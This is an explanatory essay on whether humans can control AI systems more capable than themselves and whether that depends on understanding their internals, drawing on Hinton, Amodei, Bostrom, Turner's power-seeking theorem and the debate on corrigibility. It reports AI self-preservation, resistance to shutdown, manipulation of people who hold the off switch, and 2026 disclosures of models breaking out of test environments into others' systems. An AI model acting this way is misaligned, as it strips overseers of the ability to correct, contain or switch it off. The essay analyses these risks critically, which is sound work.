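# Can humans keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves, and does it depend on understanding them?

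## What do control and understanding mean here?

The AI control problem is how people can keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system within limits they choose once it is more capable than they are. Some leading AI researchers, most famously Geoffrey Hinton, warn that people may fail to do this. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made the fullest case for a related claim, that the outcome depends on whether researchers learn how these systems work inside before the systems become too powerful.

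1. AI systems may come to exceed human intelligence.
2. A more intelligent system can defeat controls that a less intelligent party designed.
3. We do not know how these systems work inside.
4. Without that knowledge we cannot tell whether a system is safe, or correct it if it is not.
5. So the outcome depends on gaining that knowledge in time.

The conclusion says that control requires understanding, but leaves open whether understanding is enough. A reader could accept all five lines and still expect people to lose control of a machine they understood perfectly. The conclusion is still a strong claim, because premise 4 has to rule out every other way of checking and correcting a system, including long testing, tight limits on what the system can reach, and the ability to switch it off. If one of those works without any knowledge of the system's internals, the argument fails. Premise 2 concerns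 what a smarter system *can* do, and something further would have to make it try. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat each step from a first failure to a catastrophe as a separate claim that needs its own support, and they deny that every capable AI system must seek power or resist intervention.

Experts disagree about which premises hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements into three camps. The "extinction" camp expects superintelligence soon and thinks nobody is on track to have the techniques for controlling it. The "dominance" camp expects similarly fast progress but believes that whoever builds the first superintelligence will control it and could use it to overpower every rival. This camp therefore rejects premise 2, or at least bets that engineers can get round it. People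 in the "replacement" camp mostly expect slower progress, with AI taking over much human work but leaving the economic and political order recognisable, so their disagreement with the argument tends to begin around premise 1. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the camps. The "extinction" and "dominance" camps disagree almost entirely about control, so forecasts of how fast AI will improve cannot settle their dispute.

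### What is inside an AI model

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are very large calculations. A network is made of units, each a rough imitation of a nerve cell. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate multiplier, adds up the results together with an offset, and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule turns every negative total into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is the rule, and the multipliers w and the offset b are the weights. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights.

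Those weights start out random and are then set by training rather than by a programmer. A language model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next word. A procedure then works out which small change to each weight would have improved the guess, and makes those changes. After a vast number of repetitions, the guesses are good. Developers then train the model further, using examples and rewards to push it toward giving useful answers and finishing tasks. They wrote the procedure and picked the data, and they can explain both. But nobody wrote the rules the finished model uses to answer a question, which are somewhere in the weights.

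Activations are the numbers that a model's units produce while it processes a particular input. They change with every word, whereas the weights stay the same from one user to the next. A developer can print both exactly, so the term "black box", usually used for a system whose workings nobody understands, is slightly misleading. People can see the numbers but lack a translation of them into reasons. Interpretability research tries to provide that translation. It has to deal with superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units.

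An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as new input, often for many steps. When an agent goes wrong, it has already taken an action, not just given a bad answer as a chatbot would.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend it to pursue. Here, "pursues" refers to the results the system's actions tend toward, and doesn't imply consciousness or feeling. A mismatch can arise without malice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory run by a program for maximum productivity. The program works exactly as specified, and the owner goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell.

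Superintelligence means an AI system that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means a system that could automate most of the tasks people perform. Amadori and colleagues report that some experts define superintelligence more strictly, as exceeding the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference between these two definitions of superintelligence matters for premise 2, because a system more capable than any single engineer may still face a whole company of engineers, or a government.

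### Grades of control

Control here means people's lasting ability to limit, correct and shut down an AI system, including when the system would act otherwise. Sienicki and Sienicki define control more broadly, as the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. They subtract that capacity from the capability of AI systems to get a "capability-control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), and admit that neither term has an agreed scale. The gap can widen without causing trouble if the safeguards have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be too wide. This seems a sensible way to think about preparedness, but counting understanding as part of control makes premise 4 nearly true by definition, so a fair test of the argument has to leave understanding out of the definition.

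People can keep some levels of control over an AI system while losing others. The crudest is the ability to shut it down. Another is limiting what it can do by withholding passwords, network connections or money. A third is correcting the system after something has gone wrong, through retraining or new instructions, and having the change last. The most demanding is steering its aims, which means determining what it pursues in the first place, including in situations nobody foresaw.

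Writers on the subject often use "control" without specifying which of these they mean. Wiener, for example, described checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they had escaped their maker's "completely effective control". Yet the programmer had set the aim and could rewrite the program or switch it off at any time, and the program could act only on the board. He had lost no control on any of the four grades, only the ability to foresee the program's play, which belongs under understanding.

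Even shutdown, the one grade of control that seems to need no understanding, may require some. Wiener gave a good reason for this, which is that people have to know when to shut a machine down. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because his body no longer tells him what position he is in. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working switch but not realize until too late that he should use it. The bottle manufacturer could have halted production on any day, but he learned only six months later that he should have. Sienicki and Sienicki add that shutdown may also be hard in practice, because a system may run in many places at once and people may have come to depend on it.

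Correcting a system and steering its aims also depend on the system's cooperation. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with shutdown and with changes to its goals despite having incentives to resist. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, regards it as an open question whether corrigibility can hold in a system capable enough to resist. His main concern is political. Legislatures hand power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back, all of which requires the two sides to have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Rost argues that under an imagined superintelligent authority, checks that work independently among humans would begin to degrade together, because each depends on the same capacity for oversight. This is a conceptual argument about a hypothetical case, and no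 experiment supports it. If it applies to AI systems in general, however, a company that counts shutdown, access limits and correction as three separate safeguards may be mistaken, because all three may depend on that same capacity.

### Grades of understanding

Understanding also comes in degrees. A person may be able to predict what a system will do from its past record without knowing why. A person may know the data, procedure and rewards used to train it. Someone with access to the activations may be able to read particular internal states, for example by finding the pattern that goes with a given concept. And someone might be able to explain the whole mechanism from input to action, well enough to predict what the system would do in an untested case.

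The developers of today's models know the training method, can predict a good deal of everyday behaviour from tests, and can read some internal states. According to Rost, interpretability methods now work on models of the size that companies sell, but they extract individual features (patterns that correspond to concepts) and do not explain decisions. Nobody can explain the whole mechanism of a large model. Premise 3 is therefore true of the mechanism, partly true of internal states, and false of the training method. How much this weakens the argument depends on which grade of understanding premise 4 requires, and people who state the argument often don't specify that.

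Knowing a machine's whole mechanism may not be enough to predict what it will do, so these grades may not form a ladder in which the highest includes the rest. British computing pioneers disagreed about this in a series of BBC radio talks in May 1951, which Jones (2004) reconstructs from the transcripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Their machines ran on instructions that people had written out step by step, so the mechanism was fully known. Douglas Hartree endorsed Ada Lovelace's dictum that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform. Max Newman had reservations, because even a program of moderate length can produce calculations whose course its own author cannot predict. Alan Turing rejected the dictum in its usual sense. He agreed that a machine does what we order, but said we need not know what the consequences of our orders will be.

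A person can control something without understanding it, or understand it without controlling it. Most drivers can control a car without being able to explain how its engine or antilock brakes work, while a mechanic in the back seat may know every part and be unable to slow it down. But drivers still rely on the knowledge of the engineers who designed the brakes, and a car does not look for ways around its driver, as an AI system might. Nobody understands a large neural network the way those engineers understood brakes, and premise 4 depends on whether that lack of understanding makes control impossible.

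### Where the worry comes from

The argument long predates current AI systems. Turing warned in a 1951 broadcast that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, which is premise 1. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he mentions one way to keep machines subservient, "turning off the power at strategic moments", and expects that humans would feel greatly humbled even if it worked.

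Wiener added that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance to prevent disaster, though he granted that they can probably understand any machine they build eventually. This is nearly Amodei's argument, made 66 years ago. It also works without premise 1, since a machine that is merely faster than its operators can act before they have time to criticise what it does. On premise 2, Wiener argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but can't fully have both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

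The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote, in a line reprinted by Gizmodo, that such a machine would be the last invention man need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

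The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave another reason to expect resistance. He argued that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help a superintelligent system achieve whatever final goal it had, so it would tend to adopt these as subgoals and oppose attempts to switch it off.

### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

Premise 1 is a forecast, and measurements of current systems are only indirect evidence about it. They show fast progress and very uneven abilities. On 27 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Tests whose questions or answers are not public make up 60% of the weight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Within weeks Anthropic's Claude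 Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which also reports that GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. On a harder benchmark, released on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes this benchmark, which covers eleven valuable fields, including chip design, biology, law and AI research itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the newest models were run on 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. None of these models is superintelligent in the sense of beating the best humans at nearly everything, and people disagree widely about when such a system might arrive. In a 2023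 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rost cites, the median estimate for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but the respondents had seen none of these models.

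## Why does Geoffrey Hinton warn that humans could lose control?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI systems. He worked on neural networks for decades when few others would. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, he recalls that most computer scientists thought a network with random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated. In 2012 two of his doctoral students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network named AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* reports that it far outperformed the existing technology. Google bought Hinton's start-up the next year, and he worked there until 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel, with Yoshua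 Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

For most of that time he assumed that more intelligent networks would be a good thing. He said in KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023) that he had thought networks more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, but now thought they might be only five years away. He was unsettled partly by a chatbot at Google that seemed to understand a joke he told it. In May 2023 he announced that he had left the company so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

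Hinton also had an argument about efficiency, which Hamilton (2023) sets out in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton put the network behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, at most a hundredth as many, yet he said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, knew hundreds of times more than any single person. He suggested that such networks might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain does. The comparison is rough, because a connection in a brain differs from a weight in a network and GPT-4 had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. But it reversed his assumption, held for most of his career, that the brain's way of learning was better.

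### Why digital networks can pool what they learn

Hinton expects machines to overtake people mainly because digital networks can share knowledge directly. Two copies of a network can start with the same weights and train on different material. Averaging the resulting weight changes gives both copies some of what each has learned. This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in both. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. People have to share knowledge by talking, and the listener has to adjust his own connections until he can produce similar thoughts.

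In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton estimated that people exchange perhaps 10 bits of information a second, while copies of a network exchange trillions. If a network has a trillion weights, his upper figure for ChatGPT, and each weight takes up 16 bits, a common format, the full set is 16 trillion bits. A person would need about 50,000 years to recite it at 10 bits a second, while copies exchanging a trillion bits a second could transfer it in 16 seconds.

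This comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Sixteen trillion bits of weights do not hold that many bits of knowledge, and a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the background. The pooling also happens during training. Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a thousand copies at work can send each other messages, as people do, but they do not merge what each has learned. The argument does explain how training can put more into one model than any person could learn. That supports the first premise of the control argument, that AI may come to exceed human intelligence, but it does not show what such a system would do.

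### Goals, subgoals and power

Hinton relies on an argument about goals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an example he gave in an *Atlantic* interview. Suppose people ask an AI agent to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live in a better world, and that getting rid of them probably isn't what they meant.

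In this example the smarter system is the safer one, so Hinton must be worried about more than a machine taking an order too literally. A system may accurately represent what people want and still not pursue it. He said that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they receive, not human well-being. He expects such systems to derive subgoals of their own, including staying in operation, because a system can't finish its task once it is switched off. He thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people just to get things done.

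The general form of this argument is older. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, but it can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being unplugged. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. Bostrom later extended the point to almost any final goal, and researchers call the general claim instrumental convergence. The argument requires a system that plans ahead and has a goal that more time and resources would serve, so it hardly applies to a program that answers one question and stops. It doesn't require consciousness, malice or a human-like love of power.

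Alexander Turner and four co-authors turned part of this reasoning into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their simplified world, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. They define power, roughly, as the agent's ability to reach high reward, averaged over many reward functions it might have.

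For example, an agent might either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and then settle in any one of three other final states. Four different reward values can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 a patient agent does best by staying on. With k alternatives to shutdown, staying on is best in k/(k + 1) of the assignments, a share that approaches 1 as k grows. The theorem extends this to any world with a suitable symmetry, in which the options that one choice leaves open include a copy of those that another leaves open. In such a world, the choice with more options is optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any reward function.

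Within its setting, the theorem proves that avoiding shutdown is the usual case and needs no special motive. But "usual" here comes from counting reward functions as though developers picked one at random. A company that trains a model to stop when told is deliberately aiming for one of the 6 orders out of 24, and we cannot infer from the theorem whether its training will succeed. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas a real network's learned behaviour may not maximise any reward. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to some decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that changing a parameter can point them at different targets. Turner himself has objected to people treating the first theorem as a forecast about trained models. The theorem is a good argument against the view that a machine would need human ambition to resist being switched off, but it is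 weak evidence that any particular system will resist.

In the last step of his argument, Hinton predicted that AI systems would talk people out of turning them off. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reports the prediction, which he made in an October 2023 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said the systems will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, and will be very good at convincing people. A system with no body and no weapons would then need only to win over somebody who has access. Shutdown, the crudest grade of control, would therefore depend on human judgement, which a persuasive enough system could influence. Hinton's prediction doesn't settle how far such a system could influence several people who check one another.

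### The warnings since 2023

Hinton has made this argument in public for three and a half years, but his emphasis has changed. In May 2023 he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that smart things could outsmart people and that this threatened humanity's survival. The Associated Press' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* reports that he also said he was not sure there was a solution. According to Fortune (2023), he considered a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", partly because China would carry on if the United States stopped. Later that month he was the first listed signatory of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

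In April 2025, Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub. He told CBS that you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. Nolan also reports, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, that Hinton expected AI with human-like abilities within ten years.

By August 2026, Hinton could point to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. At a conference in Las Vegas, he told CNN that he expected AI systems to become more able to escape control as they got smarter. According to Egan, in *Godfather of AI*, he didn't believe people could keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them". In the same conversation he said nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

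On 16 September Hinton spoke at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had organised for members of Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had announced it as bipartisan, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. A Korean report, SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), names John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican there. Afterwards reporters asked Hinton how long lawmakers had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he answered, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He was estimating how long Congress has to put safeguards in place. The SBS headline makes a stronger claim, that humans will probably lose control within a year if safeguards aren't built.

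In October, Hinton told the Guardian that people are creating "alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In a second Guardian interview around the start of November, he denied being a "doomer" and said that AI could bring a wonderful future, but that people might have been better off never developing it, according to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*.

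The Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk that Geoffrey Hinton co-founded, took place in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. This was the third series, as BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports. Global Risk Institute (2024) described Jacob Steinhardt's lectures as the inaugural ones, and AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025) announced a second series, by Owain Evans. Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (Shivaune Field, 2026) mistakenly calls the 2026 lectures inaugural.

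The speaker was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton introduced him by saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things", which sums up Hinton's own position. Hinton asked how people could supervise something much more intelligent than they are, and compared it to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. He also said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, though this claim needs to be tested separately.

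Two days after the first lecture, Hinton said that he had been scaring people with the idea that AI might get smarter than us within ten years, while Christiano was talking about the next 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he added, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). It isn't clear what Hinton thought might happen in 18 months. Christiano had told BetaKit and other outlets that within six to 18 months there might be systems that humanity would struggle to defeat if they tried to escape control. This is a forecast about the systems' ability, and predicting a takeover would also require predicting that they would try.

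Hinton's predicted dates have not moved steadily closer. In 2023 he said perhaps five years, in 2025 ten or less, and in late 2026 ten. In a talk reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said AI might take up to 20 years to match Einstein. The increased urgency comes more from the incidents of 2026 and from researchers who expect faster progress than he does.

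### Does he make survival depend on understanding?

Hinton says that people do not understand these systems. In the *60 Minutes* interview, he said that researchers designed only the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution. When that algorithm interacts with data, it produces complicated networks that are good at things, "but we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

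But he rarely uses this ignorance as a step in his argument. His premises are that AI will become more intelligent than people, that it will derive subgoals, and that people can't expect to outwit it. All three could be true of a machine we understood completely. When he discusses what would save us, he focuses on what the system cares about. He told CNN that people have to work out how to make AI systems benevolent, so that they care about humans more than about themselves, and he has proposed giving them something like maternal instincts. In a 2023 interview for The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he hoped that smart young people would study whether we can prevent AI from ever wanting to take over.

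So Hinton accepts that we don't know how these systems work inside, but he doesn't conclude, as Amodei does, that the outcome depends on finding out. His tiger cub comparison brings him closer to Amodei, though. The owner should worry unless he can be very sure that the grown tiger won't want to kill him, and being sure requires knowledge. Likewise, someone who built a benevolent AI system would still have to find out that it was benevolent, and couldn't rely only on how it behaved when it was less capable. Hinton doesn't say how they could be sure. Examining the system's internal workings is one possible way, and if it turned out to be the only one, his argument would lead to Amodei's conclusion.

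### What the 10 to 20% can mean

Hinton's best-known claim is that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. In a recorded question session in 2024, he said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave the lower range in public to take account of people he knew who thought the risk was smaller. On this account, the figure is an informal average of expert opinion. In the CBS interview of April 2025, he called it a "wild guess" and said he could be fairly confident only that the probability was between 1% and 99%.

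Hinton's estimate also covers different events and periods in different interviews. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) traces the 10 to 20% figure to December 2024, when he gave it for human extinction within thirty years. In the CBS interview, he gave it for an AI takeover, which people might survive. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that when the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him in September 2026 about AI killing all humans within a decade, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knows how to estimate it.

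These figures are hard to combine. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would add up to 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), which is above his range. Conversely, 10 to 20% over thirty years is roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade. He could reconcile the figures by saying that most of the danger falls in the next ten years, or that he became more worried between 2024 and 2026. Most likely he never meant the number to be used in calculations like this. He was expressing a degree of belief, which in practice means that he considers the risk far too large to ignore but well short of certain.

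Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the estimate on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. He said "All of his predictions have been wrong" and called the figure "not grounded on science". Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) also quotes him as saying "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", and reports that he thought such warnings harmful. But in the same interview he said that AI laboratories should not release products they cannot control.

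Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was warning of a serious chance of something very bad, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on it. In a fuller account of the interview in the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika, he explains that he uses a number to convey that the risk is serious, even though nobody knows exactly how serious. He told CNN that nobody could calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, so Huang's confidence was misplaced. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he added that Huang wanted to sell more chips and so had a large financial interest in not slowing AI down.

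Huang is right that the number isn't a scientific measurement, and Hinton more or less concedes this. Hinton has also made at least one bad forecast. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, and hospitals still need them. But Huang's "all of his predictions" goes too far. Hinton backed neural networks when most of the field had dismissed them, and his older forecast of 30 to 50 years for AI smarter than people now looks too slow, if anything. Huang's own estimate, that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, isn't based on a measurement either. If nobody can calculate the risk, an estimate near zero needs as much justification as an estimate of 10%.

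The bus comparison works as an argument for caution, since a person can reasonably refuse a risk he can't measure precisely. But it assumes that staying off the bus is possible and wouldn't mean giving up much. In 2023 Hinton thought a pause was out of the question, and he has always said that AI promises great benefits in medicine. His remark about Huang's motives may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the probability.

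### Why other experts disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the step in the argument from intelligence to a desire for control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved a drive to dominate because they descend from social animals that competed for rank, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. In an online debate the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard reply that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself whatever its history. LeCun answered that this would matter only if people able to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them goals without safeguards. He proposes building in guardrail objectives that a system must satisfy whatever else it does.

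LeCun also thinks that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the physical world and can't plan properly. He therefore disagrees with Hinton less than it seems. He has described such models as uncontrollable in their current form, and he expects safety to come from a different design in which engineers can specify the objectives. If developers reached superintelligence by training larger versions of today's networks, it isn't clear how they could build in his guardrails. His confidence therefore depends largely on his prediction about which kind of AI will succeed.

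Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who heads the company World Labs, objects to the way people discuss the risk. On a panel with Hinton in August 2026, she criticised "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", and also "total utopian talk". She described AI as a very powerful tool which, like every tool, can do good but does harm if people use it the wrong way. A tool has no subgoals, so if her description is accurate, Hinton's argument doesn't apply to AI. The description fits a chatbot better than it fits an agent that works for hours without supervision.

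The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint, that researchers are building "interactive fiction" and not beings. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right. Hinton's talk of alien beings does invite Marcus's objection, but Lichtenberg's conclusion seems hasty, because the argument about subgoals needs only a system that acts effectively toward a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

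A survey of AI experts found a split similar to the one between Li and Hinton. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 experts about their familiarity with AI safety concepts, their objections to the field and their reactions to its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups differed over how much AI safety matters, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's subgoals, and the least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such concepts.

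Field infers from this that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That may be right, but skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. The sample is also small, and experts interested in the topic may have been more willing to answer. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the disagreement, because LeCun has known the argument well since at least 2019 and still thinks it is wrong.

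## Can a less intelligent party control a more intelligent one?

Hinton has remarked that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. This is a claim about the past, so we can check it against the examples people usually give. If it holds, it supports premise 2 of the argument, that a more intelligent system can defeat controls that a less intelligent party designed. Other evidence comes from computer scientists' attempts to prove that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine, and from experiments since 2023 in which weak AI models supervise strong ones.

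### Babies, employers, voters and tigers

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, although it understands almost nothing. This response evolved because mothers who couldn't ignore crying raised more surviving children, and custom and law reinforce it. Hinton's idea of giving AI systems something like maternal instincts draws on this case. But the baby has very little control in the sense used here. It can't limit what its mother does, correct her mistakes or replace her, and it didn't choose her aims.

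In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, on the assumption that the exercise would do him good. The baby has delegated control, which means that someone looks after it. The example therefore shows that a less intelligent party can do well in the care of a more intelligent one. It would carry over to AI only if developers could produce by training the kind of care that evolution produced over millions of years, and could then find out whether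 they had succeeded.

Employers are a better precedent, since they routinely direct people who know more than they do. A hospital owner who knows no medicine can still set a surgeon's hours, inspect her results and dismiss her. Property and employment law support his authority, and she needs a salary. He doesn't have to understand her reasoning. Rost borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people can reasonably defer to an authority they don't understand, as long as they can assess its track record. The owner can assess the surgeon's by counting how many of her patients recover.

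Some of this fails for an AI system, which has no career to protect and can't go to prison. But its owner can do things no employer can, such as copying the system, testing the copies in thousands of situations, and going back to an earlier version if a new one disappoints. Yampolskiy quotes a researcher named Baumann, who argues that the designers of an artificial agent can choose its internal structure and goals, whereas a company can't design its employees. That overstates what developers can do at present, because they choose the data and rewards but have to accept whatever goals the training produces.

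A track record may also be weaker evidence for trusting an AI system than for trusting a human expert. A surgeon's results are good evidence partly because they are hard to fake for years, and because a patient can ask a second surgeon who has no reason to cover for the first. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check because it has the same weights and probably the same blind spots.

Voters know much less about monetary policy or missile procurement than the officials who handle them. They control those officials through elections and courts, and as a last resort through their numbers, because a government needs millions of people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders. But it isn't clear that voters are the less intelligent party. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that a diverse group deliberating together does better than individual experts.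 If she is right, the electorate may be wiser than its ministers, and the example doesn't bear on premise 2. By contrast, Rost expects a superintelligent agent to understand the people it serves far better than they understand it.

Dependence is probably the check on governments that transfers best to AI. Today's AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. This gives people leverage over AI systems, however clever they become, as long as machines can't do this work themselves. People's advantage in numbers transfers less well, since a company can run many thousands of copies of one model.

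Between species, the record is close to what Hinton says. The clearest exceptions are parasites. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of dogs and people in ways that help it spread. But natural selection tuned the virus by trial and error over a vast number of hosts, and nobody proposes learning to control superintelligence through that many failures. Humans control almost every other large animal. A common explanation, included in Yampolskiy's collection of opinions, is that people control tigers because they are smarter, not because they are stronger. That holds for humanity as a whole but not for most individuals. An unarmed zoologist knows far more than a tiger but would probably lose a fight with one. People control tigers with rifles, fences and sedatives, which thousands of other people designed, made and paid for.

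### Is it intelligence or power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object that the debate about superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, but human power has grown enormously because people have accumulated tools and institutions. On this view, control depends on who holds the resources and permissions, and people can decline to give these to an AI system. They also think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI tools, and they doubt that the systems would be far ahead in most real tasks. They therefore expect fairly ordinary methods, such as monitoring, audits and narrow permissions, to keep such systems under control.

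Sienicki and Sienicki agree with part of this. They list six conditions for an AI system to cause a catastrophe on its own, and capability is only one of them. The system would also need autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and the safeguards around it would have to be weak.

The usual answer is that a more intelligent party can gain power it wasn't given. Human intelligence produced the tools and institutions that made humans powerful, while chimpanzees had just as much time and didn't develop them. A very capable AI system might likewise gain access by earning money, finding flaws in software or persuading people. It may not need to, because companies voluntarily give agents passwords and network connections, without which the agents wouldn't be worth much to the people paying for them.

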